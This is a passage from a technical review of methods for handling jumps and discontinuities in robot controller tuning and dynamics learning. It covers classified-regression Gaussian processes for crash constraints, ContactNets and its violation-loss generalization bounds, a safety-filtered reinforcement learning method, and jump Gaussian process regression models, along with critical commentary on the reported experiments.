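The model that Marco and colleagues propose, a Gaussian process for classified regression (GPCR), needs no penalty. It assumes a latent function g, which has a value at every parameter, including those where the run fails. A successful run returns a noisy measurement y of g and the label "success". A failed run returns only the label "failure", which the model reads as the statement that g lies above c. The likelihood, meaning the probability of an observation given the value of g, has one form for each case:

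success with measurement y: H(c − g) · N(y; g, s²)

failure: H(g − c)

H is 1 if its argument is zero or positive and 0 otherwise, and N(y; g, s²) is the normal density of y with mean g and noise variance s². A failure is equally likely under all values above c.

Multiplying these terms by the GP prior gives a normal distribution over the values of g at the tested parameters, cut off at c in every direction: values at successful parameters must lie below c, and values at failed ones above it. This distribution has no convenient formula. Marco and colleagues approximate it by expectation propagation, a procedure that looks for a normal distribution with the same total probability, mean and covariance as the truncated one. In their tests it performed about as well as a sampling method and took much less time. With the approximate mean m and covariance C at the tested parameters, the prediction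 for a new parameter is

μ(a) = k(a)ᵀ K⁻¹ m and σ²(a) = k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − C K⁻¹) k(a),

and the probability that a run at a succeeds is Φ((c − μ(a)) / σ(a)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Unlike in an ordinary GP with a fixed kernel, σ now depends on the outcomes, since C does.

In the example above, suppose g is the cost and c = 1.1. Before the failure, the predicted cost at a = 0.7, based on the two successful runs, is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.74. Ruling out costs below 1.1 raises the mean to 1.65 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.43. The failed run then acts like an imprecise measurement of 1.65, and the predictions become 0.90 at a = 0.4 and 1.14 at a = 0.55, much closer to the true cost than with a penalty of 10. The estimated probability of success at a = 0.55 falls from 71 to 37 per cent, so the search is less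 likely to try that point, though it still can.

GPCR models a latent function that is continuous across the border, so the abrupt change appears only in the labels. This makes the fit better behaved, but it gives no bound on what happens at an untried parameter. Marco and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee the constraints hold, even at a parameter where a run has succeeded, because the measurement there is noisy.

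### Learning the threshold

The value of c is usually unknown. An engineer may know that high motor currents shut a robot down but not the current at which this happens. Marco and colleagues therefore estimate c from the data by choosing the value that makes the observed measurements and labels most probable. Expectation propagation yields this probability as a by-product.

On its own, this rule fails early in a search. Lower values of c make the labels more probable if every run so far has failed, so the best estimate is minus infinity, and it is plus infinity if every run has succeeded. A prior distribution on c prevents both extremes. The 2019 version uses a wide normal distribution and sets c to zero until a run succeeds. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) uses a gamma distribution that starts at the worst successful measurement, which keeps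 the estimate above all successful measurements. The 2020 method also refits the kernel's length scale and variance after each experiment. The 2019 version keeps them fixed because fitting them to a few early runs can make the search ignore the rest of the range.

The algorithm then uses the learned threshold to choose the next experiment. In the 2020 version, it multiplies the expected improvement at each parameter by the estimated probability of success and runs the parameter with the highest product. Until a run succeeds, it uses the probability alone. After that, it can choose a parameter with a 60 per cent chance of success, which SafeOpt would never try, over one with a 99 per cent chance if the expected improvement is sufficiently larger.

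### Experiments on two robots

The 2019 study again used Apollo and its pole. A run counted as failed when the robot's hand moved more than 13 cm from its starting position or accelerated at more than 3 m/s². Marco and colleagues describe one learning run for each of three tasks, and they describe no test of a competing method on the robot.

In the first task, which had two parameters, the algorithm learned about both limits only from whether each experiment succeeded or failed, and 17 of 30 experiments failed. The controller it finally recommended had an average cost of 0.75 over five repetitions. In the second task, the algorithm also received the measured displacement of the hand whenever it stayed within its limit. Seven of 30 experiments returned no cost, seven returned no displacement, and the recommended controller reached a cost of 0.41. The estimated displacement limit was 12.75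 cm, close to the true 13 cm. Because the algorithm was run only once on each task, the difference in cost may be partly due to luck.

The third task had five parameters, and 65 of 80 experiments failed. The first success came in experiment 52, with a cost of 0.569, and the estimated threshold was then 0.602. In experiment 69, a controller that barely stabilized the pole returned a cost of 51.64, and the threshold rose to 51.52. A fixed penalty of, say, 10 would have forced another restart after this result. The final controller had a cost of 0.34, the lowest of the three tasks. This failure rate is acceptable only because a failed balancing attempt has minor consequences. The team had also programmed the robot to switch to a known stable controller, but some settings were so aggressive that this controller could not recover the balance and safety mechanisms had to stop the robot.

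The 2020 study used Solo, a light four-legged robot that had to jump as high as possible. A high jump needs a high current, but if the current is too high, the voltage drops, the control boards shut down all motors and the robot crashes on landing. Marco and colleagues tuned four gains in 50 jumps. They constrained the sum of the peak currents in the eight motors, which they could measure only in successful jumps. Ten failures occurred in the corner of the range with high proportional gains, and the gains for the best jump, number 26, were close to that corner.

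The best gains gave an average jump height of 0.784 m over ten repetitions, compared with 0.65 m for the best manually tuned jump reported earlier for the same robot. The paper reports a 34 per cent improvement, which is correct for height measured from the resting position of 0.25 m. Measured from the floor, the improvement is 21 per cent. Manual tuning was the only comparison on the robot, so the experiment does not show whether a well-chosen penalty would have done as well.

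Marco and colleagues estimated the threshold at 112.34 A and suggest storing it for later safety mechanisms. Relying on it that way would be risky. No failed jump returned a current measurement, so the estimate depends on the labels, the kernel and the prior, and it cannot be checked because nobody knows the true limit.

### How many experiments remain safe

The same study compares the two aims directly in simulation. Marco and colleagues minimized three standard test functions under a constraint that makes exactly half of the range unsafe, with the unsafe half split into separate blocks. They ran each search 100 times, with 100 experiments per search. The average percentages of safe experiments were as follows.

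| Method | 2 parameters | 6 parameters | 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed high penalty | 70.0 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| GPCR | 79.4 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| Standard constrained BO, told the threshold and the constraint value after failures | 75.1 | 48.1 | 92.9 |
| GP classifier that expands a region around the first success | 96.1 | 80.9 | 86.1 |
| SafeOpt | 100 | not computed | not computed |

Half of the range is unsafe, so experiments chosen at random would be safe about 50 per cent of the time. With ten parameters, the fixed penalty was hardly safer than random choice. GPCR had fewer failures than any of the three penalty rules tested and found lower costs, but with two parameters about one in five of its experiments still failed. SafeOpt had no failures, but it never left the block where it started and so missed better settings elsewhere. With more parameters, it was too slow to run.

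The constraint in these simulations is a smooth product of sine functions, and only the information about it stops at the threshold. The results therefore support using GPCR where a measurable quantity such as current rises gradually towards a limit. In the step example, the safe side is flat, so measurements there would not show that the edge was near.

### Jumps without failures in software tuning

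Sometimes measurements are valid on both sides of a jump. In *Non-smooth Bayesian Optimization in Tuning Problems* (2021), Luo, Demmel and colleagues tune software for speed. One of their tasks is multiplying two large matrices, which a program usually splits into square blocks. Larger blocks reduce the traffic between the processor's fast cache and slower memory, until the blocks no longer fit into the cache and the speed drops. For matrices with 1,000 rows on one processor, the best block size was 112, and by about 160 the speed had fallen to a plateau.

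Luo and colleagues want a better fit and a faster search. They have neither of the two safety aims, because a slow setting wastes some computing time but damages nothing. Their method groups the measurements by both parameter and result, assigns each untried parameter to a group and fits a separate GP to each group.

In 50 searches of 40 measurements each, on a test function with one straight edge, the best point found by an ordinary GP was on average 0.083 away from the true maximum. Using two groups reduced the distance to 0.068, while using three increased it slightly, to 0.086. Giving the algorithm the exact position of the edge produced the best fit but raised the distance to 0.160. A model that represents a jump more accurately may therefore lead to a worse search. The most favourable result, an improvement in up to 90 per cent of repeated runs, comes from a function with a sharp valley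 but no jump.

### Penalties that adapt to the model

von Rohr, Stenger and colleagues (2024), in *Local Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning with Crash Constraints*, return to penalties but let the model set their size. They object to the discontinuity that a fixed penalty creates, because their method needs a differentiable function. It estimates the gradient of the cost at the current parameters from a few nearby experiments, takes a step downhill and repeats. For this they assume that the cost function is a random draw from a GP whose kernel is at least twice differentiable.

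For a crashed run at a_c, they add an artificial measurement to the data, with the value

max( μ(a_c), μ(a_now) ) + 3 σ(a_c),

where a_now is the current parameter and μ and σ come from the successful runs. The result is worse than the model expected by three standard deviations, and never better than the prediction for the current parameter. As more data arrive, the algorithm recalculates the value. In the example with a failure at a = 0.7, the artificial cost would be 1 + 3 · 0.74 = 3.2. The predictions would then be 0.66 at a = 0.4 and 1.48 at a = 0.55, so the distortion is much smaller than with a penalty of 10 but still noticeable.

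The method therefore assumes a smooth cost only in the region where runs succeed. The artificial data extend this cost into the crash region so that a smooth model can fit it. The method does not handle a second jump within the successful region, such as one that occurs when a valve reaches its stop.

Von Rohr and colleagues tested the algorithm on a system of connected water tanks, where a run counts as a crash if the water rises above a set level. On the hardware, they first tuned two parameters with a limit of 7.5 litres. None of the 33 experiments crashed, and the control error fell by about a third in an hour and a half. With the limit lowered to 6.1 litres, three experiments crashed and the final result was similar. In a third task, with five parameters, the error halved over 54 experiments without a crash. The algorithm's small steps probably explain much of the low crash count, because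 they keep the search close to settings that have already worked. After a crash, the algorithm returns to an earlier successful setting, which is safe only if the same setting always has the same outcome.

Von Rohr and colleagues compared their method with random search in simulation, using five tasks with ten runs each. Random search solved the two-parameter tasks at least as quickly but found much worse controllers on tasks with five or more parameters. They did not compare their method's crash counts with those of GPCR or a fixed penalty, either in simulation or on hardware. The method aims to keep failures rare, and they assume there is some way to detect a crash and reset the machine.

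### Current practice

In their 2026 review, Stenger and colleagues treat crash constraints and safe BO as separate problems, each with its own methods, and criticize earlier reviews for overlooking or conflating such variants. They also find that research on controller tuning lacks standard test problems, and have started a small collection of them called TuneControl. Without such tests, nobody can rank these methods by their failures, because the robot dog experiment used a human tuner for comparison, the water tank experiment used random search, and the tasks differ in how much of the range is unsafe.

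According to Stenger and colleagues, engineers often use their expertise before the first experiment to choose the parameters and the range to search. In the review's cart-pole example, the single gain is limited to between −10 and −2. If engineers have an approximate model of the machine, they can also use it to choose the starting point or to calculate stability margins that constrain the search. A range that excludes the edge removes the jump from the problem, but it also excludes any good settings outside that range. This protects the machine only to the extent that the expert or the model is right about where the edge is.

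### Classifiers for constraints that only pass or fail

Some users want to avoid violations during the search, but their constraint returns only a label, "safe" or "unsafe", and no number even when it holds. One option is to replace the GP for the constraint in safe BO with a probabilistic classifier, which learns from labels and estimates the probability that a parameter is safe. Ramos Garces, De Boi and colleagues (2024) study this approach for the isotope separator at MYRRHA, a research reactor facility, in *Efficient tuning of an isotope separation online system through safe bayesian optimization*. They point out that violations may occur because the theoretical guarantees of safe BO do not apply to discontinuous functions, such as a constraint with only these two values.

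A GP classifier loses the guarantee because of how it is usually constructed. It has a continuous latent function f and, in a common version, turns it into a probability of success Φ(f(a)). Suppose a machine always succeeds just below 0.6 and always fails from 0.6 on. The true probabilities are 1 and 0, which no finite value of f can produce. Even f = 3 implies one failure in about 740 runs. A bound on the RKHS norm of f therefore cannot describe this machine, however large the bound is. The labels also don't show how close a safe setting is to the border, since a narrow pass and a comfortable one get the same label.

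Ramos Garces and colleagues added a simulation of the process to supply the missing information. Their simulation-informed GP turns the pass-or-fail constraint into a piecewise function that safe BO can handle. In tests on a computational model of the separator, this method led to significantly fewer violations than two standard ways of fitting a classifier, the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation. They also examined how accurate the simulation has to be for the method to be worthwhile.

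The algorithm comes from safe BO, but this evidence only supports using it to reduce violations, not to certify that each experiment is safe. Certification would also require a proven bound on the simulation's error near the boundary of the safe region. For example, if that boundary is at 0.62 in the simulation but 0.6 on the machine, a run at 0.61 would look safe in the simulation but fail on the machine.

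## Learning contact dynamics, 2020 to 2026

Besides the crash constraints in tuning, jumps also occur in the function f that gives the next state, which some controllers learn and use for planning. When a foot lands or a gripper closes, a tiny difference in the current state can determine whether there is contact during the next time step. From 2020 on, a group at the University of Pennsylvania studied how neural networks learn such functions and proposed a way to learn them from smooth parts.

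### A mass that falls onto the ground

In *ContactNets*, Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020) explain the problem with a mass that moves only up and down and stops dead when it hits the ground. Its state consists of the height z and the velocity v. If the mass stays in the air, its state after a time step Δt is

v′ = v − 9.81 Δt and z′ = z + v Δt − (9.81/2) Δt².

If this z′ is below ground level, the mass instead ends the step at rest on the ground, with z′ = 0 and v′ = 0.

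If the mass starts at a height of 1 m and is thrown upwards at 3.91 m/s, then after Δt = 1 s it is still just above the ground and falling at 5.9 m/s. If it is thrown at 3.90 m/s, it has already landed and its velocity is 0. A difference of 0.01 m/s in the present velocity therefore changes the next velocity by 5.9 m/s. The next height is almost the same in both cases, so only the velocity jumps, and the jump height J is the impact speed.

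Friction makes the sideways velocity jump at landing too. Under Coulomb's law, the sideways impulse is at most the friction coefficient times the vertical impulse. With a coefficient of 0.3 and an impact at 5.9 m/s, the mass instantly loses up to 1.8 m/s of sideways velocity, and it sticks if it had less than that. If the mass is already sliding on the ground, friction slows it to zero and then holds it there, so the next velocity has a corner there but no jump.

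Simulators often use a rule that replaces the jump with a steep slope. In the version that Bianchini, Halm and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Generalization Bounded Implicit Learning of Nearly Discontinuous Functions*, a landing mass reaches the ground exactly at the end of the time step:

v′ = max( v − 9.81 Δt, −z/Δt ).

This function is continuous, but its slope with respect to height is 1/Δt during a landing. For Δt = 0.005 s, the slope is 200, and the next velocity of a mass falling at 1 m/s changes from about −1 m/s to 0 over 5 mm of height. Halving the time step makes the simulation more accurate but also doubles the slope.

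### What stiffness does to a neural network

A third model treats the ground as a damped spring with stiffness k per unit of mass. The velocity changes over roughly 1/√k seconds, which is 0.1 s for k = 100 and 0.02 s for k = 2,500. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) used this model in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* to isolate the effect of stiffness on learning.

Their first test system is again the falling mass. Each network predicted the mass's velocity after one second from its initial velocity, which lay between −3 and 5 m/s. For each of the two stiffnesses above, they trained 100 networks, each on its own 20 noisy measurements, with 20 more to decide when to stop training. On the stiffer ground, the training loss was 197 per cent higher, the squared error against the true function was 413 per cent higher, and the variance between the networks was 309 per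 cent higher.

The true function in this test is continuous for both stiffnesses, so a network could in principle represent it, and the rule that a continuous model misses a jump of size J by at least J/2 does not explain the errors. Parmar and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the training methods, which tend to select the smoothest curve that fits the data.

Their second system is a 10 cm cube that rolls like a die in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They varied the contact stiffness k and adjusted the damping to keep the impacts equally elastic. They trained a network with a memory of 16 time steps to predict the cube's next velocity, and tuned its settings separately for each stiffness so that stiff contact was not at a disadvantage.

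Noisy measurements make stiff systems harder to predict even when the physics is known. To account for this, Parmar and colleagues also used the simulator itself to predict the next velocity from the noisy state.

| Stiffness k | Average deepest penetration of the ground | Simulator's own mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 mm | 0.0032 |
| 300 | 26 mm | 0.011 |
| 2,500 | 12 mm | 0.0836 |

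On the stiffest ground, this unavoidable error was only about half of the network's training error. With plentiful data, the remaining error was nearly ten times larger than on the softest ground. Networks trained on 5,000 rolls on stiff ground still fitted their training data worse, relative to the simulator, than networks trained on 100 rolls on softer ground.

The generalization error, the error on new data minus the error on the training data, followed a similar pattern. Going from 50 to 5,000 rolls reduced it by a factor of more than 100 for the two softer settings, but by a factor of less than 10 for the stiffest. In predictions over 50 time steps, about a third of a second, networks trained on 5,000 stiff rolls did worse than networks trained on 50 soft ones.

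These results all come from simulation, and the cube has no motors. Real contact is stiffer, which probably makes it harder to learn. Even the stiffest setting, which is close to MuJoCo's default, lets the cube sink 12 mm into the ground. The slow decline of the generalization error matters most for a safety bound, because a small error on the training data does not guarantee a similar error on new landings, even after thousands of trials.

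### ContactNets: learning the distance and computing the jump

Instead of training a network on the jump, ContactNets learns smooth quantities from which a simulator can compute it. The method starts from the balance of momentum. For the falling mass, this is

m (v′ − v) = −9.81 m Δt + λ,

where λ is the impulse from the ground, meaning the contact force multiplied by its duration. Pfrommer and colleagues assume that the mass and all forces other than contact are already known. The jump is then entirely in λ.

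The method learns the distance between bodies that may touch and the directions in which contact forces act, rather than learning λ directly. For the falling mass, the distance is z − ẑ, where ẑ is an estimate of the ground height. This distance is linear in z, and even for a tumbling cube, the distance between a corner and the floor changes smoothly with the cube's position and orientation.

The simulator calculates the impulse from three conditions. The distance at the end of the step must not be negative, the impulse must not be negative because the ground cannot pull, and at least one of the two must be zero. A mass that stays in the air gets no impulse, and a mass that would otherwise enter the ground gets exactly the impulse that stops it. For friction, the simulator uses the permitted sideways impulse that removes the most energy, so friction opposes the sliding. Other researchers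 learn separate dynamics for each mode, but even simple systems have a very large number of contact combinations.

Training this model on its prediction error would reintroduce the jump, this time in the loss. Suppose a recorded throw starts at 3.85 m/s and ends at rest at height 0. Without the ground, the mass would have ended at −0.055 m. If ẑ is −0.05, the model correctly predicts a landing, and the squared error in height and velocity is 0.0025. If ẑ is −0.06, the model predicts that the mass is still falling at 5.96 m/s, and the squared error is 35.5. The loss is nearly flat on either side of the jump, so following its slope does not bring an optimizer back across.

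Pfrommer and colleagues instead measure how badly the recorded motion violates the contact conditions. The recording already reveals the total contact impulse F, which is 5.96 in this example if the mass is 1 kg. The training procedure looks for an impulse λ that is close to F and also fits the estimated ground height:

loss = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of (z′ − ẑ)² λ² + (F − λ)².

The first term penalizes an impulse acting across a gap. The minimum is F² d² / (1 + d²), where d = z′ − ẑ. It is 0.09 for ẑ = −0.05 and 0.13 for ẑ = −0.06, so the loss changes gradually where the prediction error jumped. For three-dimensional motion, the method adds penalties for penetration and for friction that fails to oppose sliding. Finding the impulses remains a convex problem, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

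### The cube experiment

To test ContactNets on real data, the team tossed a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden surface, tracked it with three cameras, and kept 570 of 750 tosses. One version of the method learned only the positions of the cube's corners and the orientation of the surface, and another added a neural network for more general shapes. The only baseline was an ordinary network that predicted the contact impulse directly and was given the same information about the other forces.

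Pfrommer and colleagues report that ContactNets can predict realistic impacts and sticking after training on 60 seconds of recorded motion. With 32 training tosses, both versions of ContactNets predicted the cube's position about as well as the baseline did with 256, and its rotation better. In the baseline's predictions, the cube sank into the surface by more than 20 per cent of its width on average, and more training data hardly reduced this. The average for the simpler version of ContactNets was just under 2 per cent.

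The comparison favours ContactNets in one respect, because its training started from the true corner positions and surface orientation with random errors added, while the baseline had no comparable information about the cube. The errors were large, with a standard deviation of 40 per cent. Pfrommer and colleagues also found that a version without a built-in cube shape was hard to train, because it could start with a ceiling above the cube instead of a floor below it. The method assumes that bodies are rigid and do not bounce, and that all forces except contact forces are known exactly.

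Under these assumptions, ContactNets fits contact much better than the ordinary network, but it provides no uncertainty tube. If the estimated ground height is slightly wrong, the model predicts landing slightly too early or too late, and its output does not indicate that the velocity may be wrong by J.

### Generalization bounds for three losses

Bianchini and colleagues examined whether the violation loss has a theoretical advantage as well. They compare three ways of measuring how well a model with parameters θ fits a recorded input x and output y:

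- explicit: ‖y − f(x)‖², where the model learns f directly;
- naive implicit: ‖y − g(x, λ)‖², where λ must first minimize a learned function h that measures violations of the contact conditions;
- violation: the minimum over λ of ‖y − g(x, λ)‖² + h(x, y, λ)/ε.

Here g computes the next state from a given impulse. The first two losses measure the prediction error. In the third, λ may violate the conditions slightly if this improves the fit, and ε sets how strongly the loss penalizes violations.

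For each loss, Bianchini and colleagues limit how much the average on new data can exceed the average on n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

44 L_θ R √(p/n) + C √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The model has p parameters whose overall size is at most R, and C is the largest possible loss. L_θ is a Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, not its input. In the falling-mass example, θ is the estimated ground height, and a small change in it can greatly change the predicted velocity. The steepness of contact therefore enters the bound through L_θ.

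| Loss | Slope that enters L_θ | Value for the falling mass |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Predicted velocity as θ changes | 1/Δt = 200 |
| Naive implicit | Impulse as θ changes, with the conditions enforced | m/Δt = 200 |
| Violation | Impulse as θ changes, with violations allowed | m²/2ε = 2 |

The values are for a mass of 1 kg, a time step of 0.005 s and ε = 1/4. With the first two losses, the bound grows without limit as the time step shrinks. With the violation loss, it stays bounded because the term ‖y − g‖² keeps λ close to the recorded impulse even when the estimated ground moves. The bound falls as 1/√n, so a constant ten times larger requires 100 times as much data for the same guarantee. In this example, the prediction losses require more than 100 times as much data as the violation loss.

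The explicit model may do better than its bound, since a large upper bound does not prove that a method generalizes badly. The low bound for the violation loss also involves a tradeoff in ε. As ε grows, the loss penalizes forces across a gap or a mass inside the ground less, so a model can have a small loss without describing the motion well. As ε approaches zero, the violation loss approaches the naive implicit loss and its advantage disappears.

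### Distance to the graph

The graph of a function is the set of all its input-output pairs. Bianchini and colleagues measure a model's quality by the distance from a recorded pair (x, y) to the nearest point of the model's graph:

d(x, y) = minimum over x̄ of √( ‖x̄ − x‖² + ‖f(x̄) − y‖² ).

This distance allows for errors in the input as well as the output. That is reasonable for dynamics, because the same cameras measure the present state and the next one. If f has Lipschitz constant L with respect to its input, and the prediction error at x is e, then

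e / √(1 + L²) ≤ d ≤ e.

Prediction error and graph distance are nearly equal for a slowly varying function, but when L = 200, a prediction error of 1 can correspond to a graph distance of only 0.005.

The violation loss limits this distance for a simple reason. It is zero only if some λ explains the output exactly and satisfies the contact conditions exactly, which means that the pair lies on the model's graph. Bianchini and colleagues then assume quadratic growth, a condition under which the loss is at least μ/2 times the squared distance to the set where it is zero. It follows that

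d² ≤ (2/μ) · violation loss.

They prove that the falling mass satisfies the condition with μ = 1 for ε = 1/4, so for that system the squared graph distance is at most twice the loss. The condition has to be proved separately for other systems.

In the step example, the learned function can have a large error even when its graph is close to the true one. Suppose the learned function is correct except that it drops at 0.61 instead of 0.6. At a = 0.605 the true value is −1 and the learned value is 1, so the error is J = 2. But the learned graph contains the point (0.61, −1), which is only 0.005 away from the true point (0.605, −1). However small the shift, the error in value is still J over a range of inputs.

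A bound on graph distance could still support a valid tube if it held everywhere. If every point on the true graph lies within r of the learned graph, the true value at x is within r of some value that the learned function takes within a distance r of x. The lower bound at x is the smallest learned value in that neighbourhood minus r, and the upper bound is the largest plus r. With r = 0.01 in the step example, the tube is narrow except within 0.01 of the learned edge, where it spans both levels. An algorithm using this tube would reject the true unsafe region and also a strip of safe parameters at most 0.02 wide.

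The 2021 result is weaker, because its generalization bound limits only the average squared graph distance over randomly drawn transitions. If that average is at most 0.0001, for example, at most 4 per cent of transitions can be further than 0.05 from the graph. This bound is marginal and applies to transitions drawn in the same way as the training data. A controller that chooses its own actions may reach landings that were rare in those data.

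Even with a uniform bound on the graph distance, the next velocity would be uncertain by J wherever the mass might or might not land within the time step. This has little effect on a planner that constrains height, because height is continuous, but a planner that limits velocity or contact force needs a margin of J at these states. Over several steps the uncertainty may disappear, for example when the mass lands one step later than predicted. It may also grow, for example when a block lands on one corner and a tiny difference in its position determines which way it tips.

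### Fewer failures on a simulated walker

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that aims to keep a robot away from states where its learned model may be wrong. The method trains seven neural networks to predict the next state and treats strong disagreement between them as a sign that the model is unreliable. It uses simulated runs of this model to train a safety filter that replaces a risky command with the nearest permitted one, penalizing the filter when a run enters a failure state or an unreliable region. The robot then collects new data with the filter on, which improves the model and enlarges the region where the robot may move.

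One of the two test tasks is Walker, a two-legged robot simulated in MuJoCo with 17 state variables and six motor commands. A run fails if the body leaves a set range of heights or the torso tilts by more than 0.9 radians (about 52 degrees). Over ten repetitions, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than each of three other methods. It walked about as well as PPO-Lagrangian, an established method that limits failures only on average.

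Eisele and colleagues measured this reduction but did not prove a limit on the number of failures. They state that safety in the model carries over to the robot only as far as the model is accurate in the trusted region, where the method relies on its predictions. They tested this accuracy on their other task, a cart balancing a pole, which involves no contact. All sampled predictions in the trusted region had an error below 0.01. They report no such test for Walker.

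The seven networks in Dyna-SAuR may also agree near a jump and still be wrong. If the data miss a narrow steep region, all seven may fit a similar smooth curve through it. The networks that Parmar and colleagues trained did vary more on stiffer ground, which suggests that disagreement can reveal some steep regions. But each of those networks was trained on its own measurements, while the seven in Dyna-SAuR share one data set.

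The failure count also excludes the first four million interactions with Walker. A partly trained controller that could step and balance collected these data without safety constraints. The comparison is fair in this respect, since the other methods received either the same data or the same number of uncounted interactions. On a real robot, however, an engineer would need existing records of that size or would have to accept any failures while collecting them.

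## Regression models that allow jumps, 2005 to 2026

ContactNets can compute the jump in velocity at a landing because the laws of contact determine when it occurs. For many unknown functions, engineers have no such law and must find the jump in the data. Statisticians have been developing regression models that do this since at least 2005, mainly for geology, materials science and computer simulations. These models divide the input space into regions and fit a separate smooth function in each. Classified regression instead keeps one continuous function across the border between success and failure.

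When a model fits a separate function on each side of a jump, measurements on one side no longer distort predictions on the other, and the fit near the jump usually improves a lot. The prediction intervals there are less trustworthy, because the faster methods estimate a single boundary and then compute the intervals as if it were known.

### Voronoi cells and trees

Park (2022) reviews the early methods in *Jump Gaussian Process Model for Estimating Piecewise Continuous Regression Functions*. In 2005, Kim and colleagues divided the input space into Voronoi cells, each containing the points closest to one centre, and gave every cell its own GP. The treed GP (Gramacy and Lee, 2008) splits the space repeatedly at a threshold on a single input, as a decision tree does, and fits a GP in each resulting box. Both methods are slow because they draw many possible partitions at random, in proportion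 to how well each explains the data. Dynamic trees (2011) are faster but allow only constant or linear functions within a box.

A treed GP suits the step example because one split at 0.6 describes the edge exactly. With two gains and a curved stability limit, it has to approximate the limit with a staircase of small boxes, each of which may contain only a few measurements. Voronoi cells can follow a slanted boundary more easily, but Park considers them too computationally demanding in three or more dimensions. Adjetey and She (2025), in *Mind the Jumps*, put the practical limit for trees at about five inputs.

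### The jump GP

A first version of the jump GP appeared in April 2021 in *Gaussian Process Model for Estimating Piecewise Continuous Regression Functions*, and Park published the full method in 2022. For each test point a₀ where the user wants a prediction, the method takes the n nearest measurements and divides only those, not the whole input space. This makes the boundary much easier to describe, because a short piece of a smooth curve is almost straight.

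The jump GP assumes that the functions in different regions are independent draws from GPs with different constant means. Park proves that an ordinary local GP, which uses all n neighbours, is almost always biased unless every neighbour has the same expected value as the test point. The jump GP is therefore designed to keep only the neighbours from the test point's region.

Each neighbour i has an unknown label zᵢ, which is 1 if it lies in the same region as a₀ and 0 otherwise. Let h₀ be the smooth function in that region. The likelihood of a measurement yᵢ is then

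N(yᵢ; h₀(aᵢ), s²) if zᵢ = 1, and a constant U if zᵢ = 0.

Park chooses U so that a measurement more than 2.5 noise standard deviations from h₀ is more likely under the label 0. The label also depends on the location, through a boundary function g:

P(zᵢ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(aᵢ))), with g(a₀) ≥ 0.

The local boundary is the set where g, a linear or quadratic function, equals zero. The condition g(a₀) ≥ 0 keeps the test point on the side with label 1. If a neighbour is well inside the region and its location alone gives label 1 a probability of 0.9, its measurement has to deviate by about 3.3 standard deviations before the label changes to 0.

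The fit has to find the labels, the boundary and the smooth function together. It starts with a rough local fit to the measurements and cuts the neighbours into two groups at the level that makes the values within each group most alike. Then it alternates between two steps:

- With the boundary and the GP's parameters fixed, give each neighbour its more probable label and update h₀ from the neighbours labelled 1.
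- With the labels and h₀ fixed, refit the boundary, the mean m, the noise variance and the kernel's parameters by maximum likelihood.

When the fit stops improving, the prediction is that of an ordinary GP trained only on the neighbours labelled 1:

μ(a₀) = m + kᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ (y − m) and σ²(a₀) = k(a₀, a₀) − kᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k.

The formula for σ treats the labels as correct. Park also describes a variational version that keeps a probability for each label, so a neighbour with probability one half counts like a measurement with twice the noise variance. This version still predicts a single normal distribution, which cannot represent two separate levels. It was also less accurate on complicated boundaries, and Park recommends the version with fixed labels.

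### How well the jump GP fits

Park tested the method on five artificial surfaces with two inputs, where the regions had means of 0 or 27 and the noise had a standard deviation of 1 to 3. More than 95 per cent of the labels were correct in most tests with a quadratic boundary. The method had a far lower error than an ordinary local GP near simple boundaries and performed about as well away from boundaries. These jumps are easy to detect because they are typically at least nine times the standard deviation of the noise.

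Three real data sets gave the following mean squared errors. The corrosion data have four inputs, the other two sets have two.

| Data | Measurements | Jump GP, linear boundary | Jump GP, quadratic boundary | Local GP | Treed GP | Dynamic tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion sensor | 10,153 | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.972 | 1.157 | 1.188 |
| Electron microscope image | 17,519 | 0.150 | 0.156 | 0.195 | 0.224 | 2.711 |
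| Carbon nanotube yield | 52 | 0.894 | 1.052 | 1.540 | 1.013 | 1.062 |

Only the nanotube data set is similar in size to those in controller tuning. On it, the linear version beats the treed GP by about 12 per cent, and the quadratic version does slightly worse than the treed GP.

The method's accuracy also falls quickly as the number of inputs grows. In a test with a flat boundary between two regions, with means of −13.5 and 13.5, the mean squared error was about 4 with two inputs. With five inputs it was 935 or 1,234, depending on the boundary model. Always predicting the mean of the wrong region would have given an error of about 740. Park attributes part of the problem to overfitting. By the paper's count, a quadratic boundary in five dimensions has 31 coefficients, more than the 25 neighbours Park recommends using.

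Park reports that the jump GP's predicted distributions also score better near simple boundaries. The paper defines this score using only the error divided by the predicted standard deviation, so it never penalizes intervals that are too wide. Park does not report how often the intervals contained the true value.

### The modular jump GP

*Modular Jump Gaussian Processes* (Flowers, Franck and colleagues, 2025) splits the fitting into separate steps that standard software can handle, because fitting everything at once can be difficult. The method assumes exactly two levels and noise-free results, such as those from a deterministic computer simulation.

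One method first sorts the measured values into two clusters, ignoring the inputs. A classifier then learns the probability p(a) that an input a belongs to one of the clusters, and p(a) becomes an additional input to an ordinary GP. This increases the distance between inputs on opposite sides of a jump. With a length scale of 0.2, the squared exponential kernel has a value of 0.995 for the inputs 0.59 and 0.61. If p is 0 at one of these points and 1 at the other, and the new input has the same length scale, the kernel value drops to about 0.000004, so the two measurements have practically no influence on each other.

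The method also adapts the number of neighbours. For each test point, it hides the value at the nearest measured input and predicts that value using different numbers of neighbours, from 12 to 160. It then uses the number that gave the smallest error to predict at the test point. On Phantom, a test surface with curved boundaries, a version without the additional input chose 43 neighbours at a point far from the boundary and 14 at a point close to it. Some of those 14 were still on the other side of the boundary, and the method cannot use far fewer because a GP needs enough data. The additional input solves this by changing which measurements count as near.

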